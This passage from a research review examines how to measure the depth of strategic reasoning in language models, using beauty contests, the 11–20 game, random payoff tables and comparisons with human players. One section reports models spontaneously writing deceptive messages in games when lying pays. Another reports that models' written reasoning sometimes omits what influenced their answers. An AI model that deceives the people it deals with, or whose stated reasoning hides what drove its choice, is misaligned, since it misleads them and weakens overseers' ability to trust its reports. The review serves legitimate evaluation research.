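| 0 | 1.000ω + 0.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
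| 0.01 | 0.999ω + 0.007 | 0.944 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.994ω + 0.035 | 0.894 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.968ω + 0.077 | 0.831 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.904ω + 0.130 | 0.776 | 0.183 |

The models reported roughly the true state plus their bias, b, and their messages revealed far more than equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues interpret this as excess truthfulness, but the reports were not literally true when b was above 0. They were informative because the simulated receiver had learned from the data how to subtract the exaggeration and recover the state. A receiver who took the reports at face value would have chosen actions roughly b too high.

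A truthful sender reports ω, a level-1 sender reports ω + b, and a level-2 sender reports ω + 2b, except near the top of the scale. The fitted reports are therefore close to level 1. The measure of information would not have shown this, because all three senders reveal almost everything to a receiver who knows how much to subtract. For the same reason, it could miss a change in exaggeration between prompts. The measure changed by less than 0.04 when the prompt told the models to maximise their payoff instead of stressing honesty, but it would also change very little if a sender switched from reporting ω to reporting ω + b.

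Even the match with level 1 has a simpler explanation. The prompt gives the sender's ideal action as ω + b, so a model could add the two numbers and report the result without considering how the receiver would interpret it. Researchers could test this by describing a receiver who subtracts b from every report. A model that reasons about the receiver should then report ω + 2b, while one that only states the ideal action should still report ω + b.

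It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When asked for the two players' ideal actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in 15 of 15 tests, GPT-4o in 13, Gemini in 10 and Llama in 1. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had set a pass mark of 90%, which only Claude reached. They advise caution about Llama, which may have echoed the number it saw, but treat GPT-4o and Gemini as having understood the game.

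The way researchers read the messages can also change the conclusion. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tried a receiver that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. These embeddings do not preserve the value of a number such as 0.0592. The receiver's average information score for the biased senders was 0.30, almost the same as the equilibrium average of 0.32. A researcher who used only this method could have mistaken the receiver's failure to read the numbers for equilibrium play.

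### Lying when it pays

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, came closer to an incentive flip. They tested eight models from 2024 or earlier in games with two players and two actions. The model chose an action in secret and then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who chose last. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named a different action from the one the model had chosen. They did not ask the models to deceive.

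In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the players' interests are opposed. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by choosing the same risky action, although each has a safe alternative. In another condition, every payoff was zero. Finally, Taylor and Bergen used Matching Pennies again but had the opponent choose before the model sent its message. The table gives the number of deceptive messages in 144 trials.

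| Model | Matching Pennies | Stag Hunt | Zero payoffs | Matching Pennies, opponent moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 34 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 |

The comparison between Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt comes closest to switching interests from opposed to aligned, and only Claude Opus deceived significantly more often in Matching Pennies. But Stag Hunt is an imperfect test of aligned interests, because the model both sends a message and chooses an action. In 164 of the 172 deceptive Stag Hunt trials, the model announced the risky joint action and chose the safe one. Taylor and Bergen suggest that this may be cautious play, which would serve the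 model's interests even in a cooperative game.

The change in the order of moves is more informative. Once the opponent has chosen, a message can't affect the outcome, so any message is a best response at every level. This condition therefore shows what the models tend to say when their message has no effect. Five of the eight models deceived significantly less often than when the opponent had yet to choose, and the same five deceived less when all payoffs were zero. This is good evidence that their messages depended on whether deception could increase their payoff.

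The models' deception rates don't show how many steps they reasoned. A sender at a fixed odd level would lie in every round of Matching Pennies, but no model lied in more than half the trials. The trials without a lie could reflect honesty, level-0 or level-2 play, or messages that did not clearly name an action. Taylor and Bergen also compared the models' scores on a mathematics benchmark with how much their deception rates changed between conditions. Only one of three correlations was significant, and it covered seven models.

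Honesty can easily affect an estimate of depth. In a separate test, Taylor and Bergen added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the Matching Pennies prompt. Deceptive messages fell from 23 to 0 for GPT-4 Turbo, from 32 to 13 for Claude Opus and from 71 to 58 for Llama 3 70B. The payoffs and the order of moves did not change, yet a researcher who scored truthful messages as level 0 would have concluded that the models were reasoning less deeply.

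## Is the model reasoning or recalling a known answer?

A language model can give a two-step reasoner's answer just because that number appeared in its training text. Accounts of the beauty contest often give 33, 22 and 0 along with the rules. A model can repeat one of these numbers without reasoning through any steps, but a researcher would score 33 as one step, 22 as two steps and 0 as equilibrium play. Benchmarks can make recall easier by using the best-known version of the game. *BehaviorBench*, for instance, asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and sets the target at 2/3 of the average.

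Models don't always repeat the published answers. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 in a three-player contest with p = 2/3. Researchers can't tell from an answer alone whether a model reasoned or recalled it, so they change the game to make the familiar answer wrong or useless and check whether the model finds the new one.

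### Reversing the direction

If p is 4/3, the target lies above the average, so each step of reasoning raises the guess. Starting from 50, a level-1 player guesses 66.7 and a level-2 player guesses 88.9. Level 3 would be 118.5, but guesses are capped at 100, so players at level 3 and above all guess 100. A model that works out its answer should give one of these numbers, while one that recalls the usual answers for p = 2/3 should give something like 33 or 22.

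The table shows Kader and Lee's estimates of τ for three values of p.

| Player | p = 2/3 | p = 1/2 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| Humans | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

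With p = 4/3, the estimate is zero for five of the six models and falls from 4.42 to 0.95 for o1-preview. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training text mostly covers versions in which guesses go down. The models understood the rules, since all six passed the test questions for this version, including ones asking for a best response to given numbers.

The estimates also fell for all six models at p = 1/2, where each step of reasoning still lowers the guess, so the change of direction can't fully explain the drop. Recall could also explain it, because a remembered number counts as fewer steps when p is lower. A guess of 22 counts as two steps at p = 2/3 but only 1.2 steps at p = 1/2.

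People also score low at p = 4/3. The human estimate of 0.36 comes from 51 of Nagel's subjects, and Ho, Camerer and Weigelt estimated a τ of 0 for p = 1.3 in 1998. Few of those subjects can have memorised the game, so a low τ here is weak evidence of memorisation. But when Kader and Lee compared raw guesses, which requires no estimate of depth, five of the six models did worse than Nagel's subjects. The upper limit of 100 hides differences above level 3, but it can't explain the zeros, because a model that consistently named 67, 89 or 100 would still have scored above zero.

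An estimate of zero means only that random play fits the guesses best, so it doesn't show that the models recited low numbers. In a separate ten-round version with p = 4/3, the opening guesses of the models other than o1-preview matched level 0, or about 50 on average. Models that recited 33 or 22 would have started lower. These models probably chose the middle of the range when the familiar steps toward lower numbers no longer applied.

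Kader and Lee give 100 as the only equilibrium of the reversed game, but with 11 players, everyone naming 0 is also an equilibrium. A player who switched from 0 to x would raise the target to only 0.12x, which is closer to 0 than to x. A model that remembered 0 as the equilibrium would therefore be right by luck, although the fit would classify its answer as random.

### Changing the payoffs behind familiar names

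Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the action names of well-known games and changed the payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets 1. The altered version raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 each and lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator to 4. This turns the dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is better if the other player has more than a one-third chance of cooperating. A model that had memorised "defect" as the answer to the dilemma would keep defecting.

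The table shows average points over 16 rounds when a model plays against a copy of itself, both with a plain prompt. Each average covers five games.

| Model | Ordinary dilemma | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |
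| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| *Both always cooperate* | 64 | 96 |
| *Both always defect* | 32 | 32 |

The models that reached 96 with the new payoffs could have done so by ignoring the change, because their score of 64 in the ordinary dilemma means that they already cooperated in every round. Georgousis and colleagues nevertheless credit them with adapting. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned on gives better evidence of computation, because it always defected in the ordinary dilemma and often cooperated once the payoff for cooperation was higher. Its scores varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 32.6, which Georgousis and colleagues count against it. DeepSeek R1 mostly kept defecting, but that doesn't prove recall, since defecting is still the best response to an opponent who will probably defect.

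Georgousis and colleagues also tried renaming the actions alone, and renaming them while changing the payoffs. They appear to have swapped the two sets of results, since scores reach 96 for renaming alone but only 64 for both changes, the reverse of what the payoffs allow two cooperating players. If they did, renaming alone made no difference to the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3, while Mistral Large's score fell from 61.4 to 52.6.

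Rock–Paper–Scissors gives a clearer contrast between recall and computation. In the textbook equilibrium, players choose each move a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when rock meets paper, which changes the equilibrium to 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. They report that many models stayed close to equal shares. This fits recall, but a model that couldn't calculate the new shares might also choose equal ones. The experiment limited answers to 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left little room for calculation. Total scores don't help distinguish these explanations, because two players who both use equal shares average zero points, as they would in equilibrium.

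*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses a version of Matching Pennies that raises one of the matching player's prizes. This leaves that player's equilibrium at half and half but changes the opponent's. When the prize is multiplied by 8, the opponent should choose the action that leads to it only one time in eight. A model that recalls "half and half" would therefore be right in one role and wrong in the other.

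### Random payoff tables

Researchers can also test models on games that have no name and no published answer. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) filled payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, with one player's gain equal to the other's loss. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, for both players' equilibrium probabilities.

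An answer counted as correct if the amounts the two players could gain by switching strategies added up to less than a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. The model had four attempts at each game, and the best one counted. A model that relied only on recall should do no better than a simple guess, while one that could compute equilibria should succeed at least in the small games.

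| Percentage of 50 games solved | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shown three solved examples | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal probability for every action | 18 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Always the action with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 38 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100 | 97 | 78 | 61 |

The 2×2 result is the most informative because these games need little calculation. In about two-thirds of random 2×2 games, the equilibrium is a single action for each player, which a player can find by comparing four numbers. The untrained model solved only 34%, less than half as many as the simple rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is best.

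Nie and colleagues conclude that models succeed at famous games by recalling the answers. They state that the same model is perfect on textbook games, but their tables include no results for those games, so readers can't check how much its score drops on other games. The requirement to return probabilities in a strict format may also have lowered the scores. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time.

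Training raised the success rate on 5×5 games from 2% to 61%, even though the model had trained only on smaller games. Some of that gain may come from learning the format. But when Nie and colleagues reordered the rows and columns, which doesn't change the game, the trained models' scores changed by only about 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores would have changed more if the models had memorised particular tables.

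These scores measure how close a model's play is to equilibrium, not how many steps it reasons. In Matching Pennies, for example, a level-2 player picks one action with certainty, which an opponent can exploit. A model could reason two steps correctly and still score poorly. To measure depth, researchers could generate random payoff tables in which each of the first few levels leads to a different action.

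### Disguising the wording

Describing a game so that a model no longer recognises it should change the model's answer if the model relies on recall, but not if it computes the answer. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, including the beauty contest, without changing the payoffs. They used some of the descriptions to fit a formula that predicts a model's answer from the numbers in the game, and tested it on a description they had left out. They then compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to that description alone. The resulting score is 0 if the two formulas predict equally well, and can rise to 1.

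The average score was about 0.20 for the beauty contest, 0.05 for choices between lotteries, and 0.53 for a game about trust. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the beauty-contest score by only 0.01. DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model, scored 0.129, and the best of the other models scored 0.161.

The wording therefore affected the answers, but this is weak evidence about recall, because every description keeps the rule that the target is p times the average, and a model could recognise the game from that. A stronger disguise would reword the rule. With 11 players, for example, the prompt could set the target at the sum of all the numbers divided by 16.5, which equals two-thirds of the average.

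Other studies describe ways to disguise a familiar game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) replaces the action names in 38 games with neutral letters and shuffles their order. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes presenting the same payoff table in several forms, including a bare matrix, a cooperative story and a competitive story, but does not run the experiment.

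Replacing 2/3 with 0.7 in a beauty contest doesn't guarantee that the question is new to a model, because the training text may already contain altered copies of it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's developers searched their training data for benchmark questions and found mathematics problems translated into Chinese and reworded to ask for a different quantity, as well as a well-known puzzle with its numbers changed. Some of these copies shared almost no wording with the original, but a model could still learn the answer from them.

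Researchers can also test recognition directly. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark of newly built video games, showed a model screenshots and asked it to name each game and describe how it works. The model recognised many games from existing benchmarks, and the paper reports the results as confirmation that its own games were new to the model. Researchers could easily run the same check for a beauty contest by asking the model, in a separate session, whether it knows the game and what people usually answer. This would show what the model could recall, but not whether it used that knowledge when it played.

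*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) argues that games are harder to memorise than fixed tests because the players create new situations as they interact. This doesn't apply to a one-shot beauty contest, where every player faces the same question. Even in chess, *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that models in Game Arena, a set of contests between language models, tended to repeat a few memorised openings. The organisers therefore added a version that starts each game from one of 20 popular openings.

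### What a drop in performance shows

An unfamiliar game may be harder to compute as well as harder to recall, so a drop in performance alone doesn't show that the earlier success came from memory. The best comparison is between a famous game and an obscure one that require the same steps and equally difficult arithmetic. A random 5×5 table is a poor match for a textbook 2×2 game because it is much harder to solve. The reversed beauty contest is a closer match for the original, because multiplying by 4/3 is about as easy as multiplying by 2/3.

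Some evidence also suggests that recall isn't the whole explanation. Kader and Lee note that Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games appear less often in the literature than the beauty contest. In those games, o1-preview still had a τ of 2.84, compared with 1.78 for people, although the intervals for the two estimates overlap widely. Some of these guessing games have multipliers above 1, so o1-preview's low score at p = 4/3 probably doesn't come from a general inability to reason towards higher numbers.

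A model may also remember a method rather than an answer. If it has learned to start at 50 and multiply by p, it can handle a new value of p without thinking about the other players. A game in which the pattern breaks can reveal this, but changing the numbers won't. In Ring 11–20, for example, subtracting 3 each time stops working after three levels. Teo argues that models retrieve a whole level of play according to the type of game, which would be an even more general kind of recall.

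### Knowing the answer and doubting the opponents

Recall and reasoning can also work together. A model may know that the equilibrium is 0 but name a higher number because it doubts that the other players will choose 0. It may also remember how people usually play and respond to that. Nagel's students averaged 36.73, and two-thirds of that is 24.5, which counts as 1.8 steps from an anchor of 50. Financial Times readers averaged 18.91, and two-thirds of that is 12.6, or 3.4 steps. A model that answered with two-thirds of either remembered average would have taken only one step, but its estimated depth would depend on which average it remembered.

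Kader and Lee's results indirectly support this possibility. Their prompt described the opponents as human, and o1-preview's estimated τ was 4.42 with 11 players but 7.09 with two. If it had recited 0 in both games, the estimates would have been the same. The difference is consistent with reasoning that people will choose numbers above 0, but that this doesn't matter in the two-player game, where 0 can't lose. However, Grosskopf and Nagel published a study of the two-player game in 2008, so o1-preview may have recalled a different answer for each version.

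Researchers could test this more directly by asking a model, in separate sessions, for the equilibrium and for the average guess it predicts for the players described. If the model's own guess stayed close to p times that predicted average as p changed, it would be using recalled information about people to calculate its response.

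## Should depth be read from the written reasoning or from the chosen action?

A model that writes a chain of thought often states the move it expects from its opponent before it submits its own. Researchers can estimate depth from either move, and Zhang and Sarkar compare the two. The submitted move is enough to predict how a model will play, since it is all that opponents face. The written reasoning matters for explaining how the model chose it, because different kinds of reasoning can lead to the same move.

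### Scoring one trial in two ways

The played depth is the submitted action's position in the game's level sequence. The stated depth is one more than the position of the action the model expects from its opponent, because a player who best-responds to a level-5 opponent is at level 6.

In the modified 11–20 game, the requests for levels 0 to 6 are 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60 and 58. Zhang and Sarkar illustrate the scoring with an invented trial in which the prompt describes a level-5 opponent. The model works down from 70, expects the opponent to request 60, and concludes that 58 is the best reply because it earns the bonus of 24. Its written reasoning has a depth of 6, one more than the level it expects from the opponent. Its action also has a depth of 6 because it submits 58, the level-6 request.

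Other answers to the same prompt would score as follows.

| Expected request | Submitted request | Stated depth | Played depth | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 6 | 6 | correct |
| 62 | 60 | 5 | 5 | wrong belief, but a best response to it |
| 60 | 62 | 6 | 4 | the action does not follow from the belief |
| 62 | 58 | 5 | 6 | right action, but not a best response to the stated belief |
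| 60 | 59 | 6 | none | no level makes this request |

A model can therefore be consistent and wrong, as in the second row, or right and inconsistent, as in the fourth.

Some trials have no usable score because the text contains no clear belief, or because a number matches no level or more than one. Zhang and Sarkar compare the two depths only when both are clear. They treat the agreement they find as an upper estimate because confused reasoning is harder to score and more likely to be wrong.

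### What people's explanations add

Economists studying human players also had to choose between stated reasoning and chosen action. In the newspaper contests that Nagel and colleagues analysed, readers were asked how they had picked their numbers. The researchers randomly selected 50 comments sent to Spektrum der Wissenschaft that described the reasoning all the way to the equilibrium. Only 21 of these 50 readers chose 0 or 1, and the average choice for all 50 was 6, about five steps from an anchor of 50.

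Coding the deepest step in each comment would have classed all 50 as equilibrium players, but a coder with only the numbers would not have known that the 29 had found the equilibrium. Coders should instead look for the belief the player acted on. A reader who has worked out that the equilibrium is 0, but expects an average of 9, should choose 6. The same rule is needed for language models, which may list several levels before settling on one.

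Some entrants' comments also showed reasoning that did not start from 50. In the Spektrum contest, 21 entrants said they had first run the game themselves, such as with friends or a school class. About half of them chose a number from 12 to 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. Most numbers in that range count as level 3, but these entrants had gathered evidence about what people choose.

Readers who explain their choices may differ from those who don't. In Expansión, where comments were optional, entrants who added one chose 25.2 on average and the rest chose 25.5, so there was little sign of a difference.

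*Persuasion* (2015) reuses some of the team messages that Burchardi and Penczynski collected and describes how two research assistants separately coded them. The assistants recorded any belief about non-strategic play and the number of best responses applied to it. A message counted as level 0 only if it showed no strategic reasoning at all, such as when the writer simply liked a number. Burchardi and Penczynski estimate that about a third of their participants played non-strategically, which the guesses alone could not have shown.

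Coders also have to pair each message with the right action. Players in *Persuasion* often changed their minds after reading a more sophisticated argument from their partner, so their final decisions partly reflected the partner's reasoning. The number a player suggested alongside the message is the better match. Researchers who study groups of language models would likewise need the choice each model made before reading the others' messages.

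### Using a language model as the judge

Zhang and Sarkar had too many texts to code by hand, so they used another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a judge. They gave it the rules of the game and the chain of thought, but not the opponent's description, the target depth or the submitted action. They asked it to copy out the values in the text, each with a word-for-word quotation, but not to assign levels. A program then checked that the quotations appeared in the text, and it calculated the depths.

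This makes the judge less likely to find the depth it expects, but the blinding is only partial. In the made-up trial, the model's text repeats that the opponent is at level 5 and names 58 as the best choice, so a judge could learn both facts from the text. Checking the quotations catches invented ones, but not real ones that the judge has misunderstood. If the judge took 62 as the model's final belief when it was only a step on the way to 60, the stated depth would be one too low.

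Zhang and Sarkar used only one judge, which comes from the same family as Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models they tested. A second judge from another developer, or people coding a sample of the texts, would show how often the coding depends on the coder.

When the prompt described the opponent, the stated and played depths were nearly indistinguishable at every target depth from 1 to 10. They stayed close even where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short of the target, so it was not stating one belief and acting on another. The comparison uses curves that summarise many trials, so the two depths may still have differed in individual trials. The close agreement is also less surprising because the prompt told the models to show all their reasoning and then submit a number, and a model whose text ends with a choice only has to copy it.

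### Wrong steps or too few steps?

At targets deeper than 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one level short, though the steps it wrote were generally correct. Zhang and Sarkar had the judge copy the series of requests each model wrote, then counted the requests and calculated how often each was a best response to the one before. In the made-up trial, the series is 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60. It has the six requests that a target depth of 6 requires, and all five steps are correct.

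The series can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped early or took the opponent's level as its own. A model that interpreted "Level 5" as the level it should play would write 70, 68, 66, 64, 62 and submit 60. Every step would be correct, but the series would be one request short, and the stated and played depths would both be 5. A model that interpreted the prompt correctly but stopped early could produce the same text.

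The measure also gives full credit to steps that only extend a pattern. The text in the made-up trial contains one comparison of payoffs, the observation that every level subtracts 2, and a list of the remaining requests, yet all five steps count as correct best responses.

### When the text and the action disagree

The stated and played depths agreed less well when the models had no description of the opponent and could only look up 30 of its past choices. Zhang and Sarkar generated these choices with three levels of noise. At the two noisier levels, the stated and played depths didn't match at any target depth. At the least noisy level, they matched closely except at target depths 1 and 10.

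At target depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game, the models identified the opponent's usual request, 52, almost exactly, so their stated depth was about 10. But in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, which corresponds to a played depth of 0.

Zhang and Sarkar treat these trials as a failure to act on a correct belief, although 70 was probably the better request against such a noisy opponent. The stated depth doesn't show this because it reduces the belief to a single number. Requesting 70 is consistent with a belief that the opponent will usually, but not always, choose 52.

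Their separate test of whether an action is a best response can account for such doubt. If a model writes that several actions are possible and indicates how likely each is, the test uses the average payoff over those actions. The stated depth is not adjusted in this way, so when the two depths differ, researchers should check the payoffs before concluding that the model ignored its own reasoning.

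The opposite gap appeared at target depth 1, where the past choices were completely random. The models described the opponent correctly but played several levels too deep. The scoring may again explain some of this, because in the all-pay auction a bid of 10 is the best response to random bids but counts as level 10.

### What agreement does not show

Suppose a model writes that its opponent will ask for 60, and the model then asks for 58. The stated belief may have led to the choice, or the model may have chosen 58 first and then written an explanation to fit. It may also have worked out each number separately from the level given in the prompt.

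Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Zhang and Sarkar state that they measure only consistency between text and action. Testing faithfulness requires changing the text or the prompt and checking whether and how the answer changes.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, added a mistake to it, reworded it or replaced it with filler, and then had the model answer. If cutting or corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not depend on it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models produced less faithful reasoning. The method can be applied to current models in games, but the rates can't, because the models tested are now old and the tasks were multiple-choice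 questions.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added a hint about the answer to the prompt. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. This method measures whether the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, but not whether the model used the reasoning it did write.

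Such omissions could easily affect estimates of depth. For instance, Kader and Lee's beauty-contest prompt included an example in which 14 won. A model might lower its guess in response but write only about taking two-thirds of 50 and then two-thirds again. Its written reasoning would show a depth of 2, even though the example also influenced its guess.

In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and colleagues (2026) object to treating this kind of text as a record of thought. Zhang and Sarkar cite their work as evidence that a model's text and its answer can be logically unrelated. The two matched closely in the described-opponent trials, so they are not always unrelated, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a match is not evidence of what caused the answer.

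Editing a model's written reasoning in the modified 11–20 game would give better evidence. Researchers could change the opponent's expected request in the text from 60 to 62 and let the model continue. If its answer moved from 58 to 60, the written belief would have influenced the choice. If the answer remained 58, the model would probably be relying on something else, such as the level given in the prompt. Researchers could also cut the text off after 64 to test whether the model needs to write the remaining steps. Zhang and Sarkar ran neither test. Even a positive result would show only that the model uses the belief when it is in the text, not that the text mentions everything that affects its choice.

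### Reading the reasoning for its style

Jia and colleagues read reasoning text to identify the kind of rule each model followed, rather than to count its levels of reasoning. They collected text from o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in three of their matrix games and compared it with the models' choices. The researchers classified the text using a fixed set of categories, without knowing which model had written it. More than one person classified part of the text as a check.

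They found that o1 mostly looked for the action with the best worst-case payoff, and this approach was explicit in nearly every text they collected from it. o3-mini usually predicted the opponent's move and responded to it, but sometimes reasoned from the worst case instead. DeepSeek-R1 began by looking for the action with the highest payoff for the opponent.

Choosing the action with the best worst case takes no steps of strategic reasoning, because it requires no prediction of what the opponent will do. Yet Jia and colleagues estimated o1's τ at 4.741 in the basic competitive game, one of the three games whose texts they read. In their printed example of a competitive game, the same choice can come from one step of reasoning about the opponent or from none. The row player's worst payoffs are −5, −10 and −5, so a cautious player chooses the first or third row, and the first has the higher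 possible payoff. A level-1 player, who expects a random opponent, also chooses the first row, because its average payoff is 1.67, compared with 1 and 0 for the others.

Longer reasoning texts did not go with better choices in these games. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its shortest texts in the cooperative game, where it did best, while its texts in the competitive game repeatedly expressed doubt without leading to a better choice. Jia and colleagues suggest that long texts often reflect hesitation. Three models and three games are too few to show that length does harm, since a game that is hard for a model could cause both longer texts and worse choices. But word count is clearly a poor substitute for counting the steps in the text.

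### Summaries of the reasoning

Some developers don't release the full reasoning text. OpenAI withheld it for o1 and o3-mini, so Jia and colleagues used whatever was available, including summaries.

Summarizing a model's reasoning affects some measures more than others. If the summary keeps the sentence in which the model expects its opponent to ask for 60, researchers can still calculate the stated depth. But if it shortens the series 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60 to 70, 68, 62, 60, the series looks too short and the step from 68 to 62 looks like a mistake. Researchers therefore can't tell from a summary whether the model took too few steps or made a wrong one.

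### Does asking for reasons change the choice?

Asking players to explain themselves might make them think harder, in which case their explanations would not describe how they normally play. Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski (2022), in *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?*, tested this with 750 students. Some decided alone and others were in teams of two. In the teams, some sent their partner nothing, some sent only a suggested decision, and some also wrote a justification. The tasks were guessing the colours of hidden cards, dividing troops among battlefields, and bidding in an auction.

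Arad and colleagues found that writing a justification did not systematically change what students suggested. This result supports using team messages as evidence of how people reason on their own, although the experiment did not use a beauty contest.

The result may not hold for language models, because the text a model writes becomes part of the input for its answer. When Jia and colleagues asked models for a chain of thought, some estimated depths rose, some fell and others stayed the same. In the basic competitive game, Claude 3 Opus improved the most. It misread the payoff table at first but corrected the mistakes as it wrote. GPT-4o declined the most. It started from the mistaken assumption that its opponent was trying to minimise its payoff, then reasoned at length from there.

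The depth a model states in its written reasoning applies only when the model writes before it answers. If the same model will later act without writing, researchers need to run the prompt with and without written reasoning and compare the actions. For models that reason before answering by default, they can do this only if the developer lets users turn the reasoning off.

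## Does an answer show the model's limit or its belief about opponents?

A player who can take ten steps of reasoning should stop at two if the other players are likely to stop at one. The best guess against Nagel's students, who averaged 36.7, was about 24.5, or 1.8 steps from 50. A player who took all ten steps would have guessed 0.9 and missed the target by more than 20. A guess of 24.5 therefore doesn't show whether the player could have taken two steps or ten.

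A player's capacity is the largest number of steps the player can follow in a given game. In the level-k model, a player plays one level above the level it expects of its opponents, up to its capacity. A player with a capacity of five therefore plays at level 3 if it expects level-2 opponents and at level 5 if it expects level-8 opponents. Because expectations can hold the level of play below capacity, a single answer gives at best a lower limit on capacity. To learn more, researchers have to change either the opponents or what the player understands while keeping the other fixed.

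### Changing the opponents

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, varied the opponents in a beauty contest. Undergraduates at New York University played in groups of eight, with p = 2/3 and a prize of $10. One set of students played against each other. Another set played against seven economics graduate students, described in the instructions as trained in such games. A third set knew they were playing against seven computers that picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random. The table gives the percentage of students at each level, using Nagel's intervals, and their average guess.

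| Opponents | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium | Not classified | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow students | 8 | 25 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 41 | 35.1 |
| Graduate students | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 35 | 28.6 |
| Random computers | 9 | 49 | – | – | – | 42 | 34.3 |

Playing against computers fixes a student's belief about the opponents, so anyone who can take at least one step should name about 32, however many more steps they could take. About half of the students did. About half also reached level 1 or higher against each of the human groups, but they were spread over several levels. Many of the students who look like level-1 players against computers would therefore probably have gone further against people. This difference doesn't show up in the average guess, which is almost the same against computers as against fellow students.

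These comparisons are between different students, but a further test had each of 54 students at the University of British Columbia make eight guesses, against opponents ranging from seven computers to seven graduate students. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers. A little over half of the 54 students seemed to guess at random throughout, and the rest adjusted their guesses to their opponents.

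The graduate students are a problem for the level-k model, which assumes that players always believe others reason less far than they do. Agranov and colleagues suggest that an undergraduate might place the graduates one level above their own. A level-2 student, who would normally name 22.2, would then expect the graduates to name 14.8 and would answer 9.9. The same student would count as level 2 in one group and level 4 in another.

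Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Georganas, Healy and Weber in which subjects faced a random opponent, the top scorer on a quiz about strategic thinking, or the bottom scorer. Only some subjects changed their play against stronger opponents, and neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted which ones would.

### Changing what the player understands

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, working paper 2014, published 2016) treats a person's reasoning capacity as variable. In its model, people act as if they weigh the mental effort of another step of reasoning against its benefit. The effort depends on the person's ability and the benefit on the payoffs, so the same person may think further when more is at stake. The person's choice also depends on how far they expect the opponent to think.

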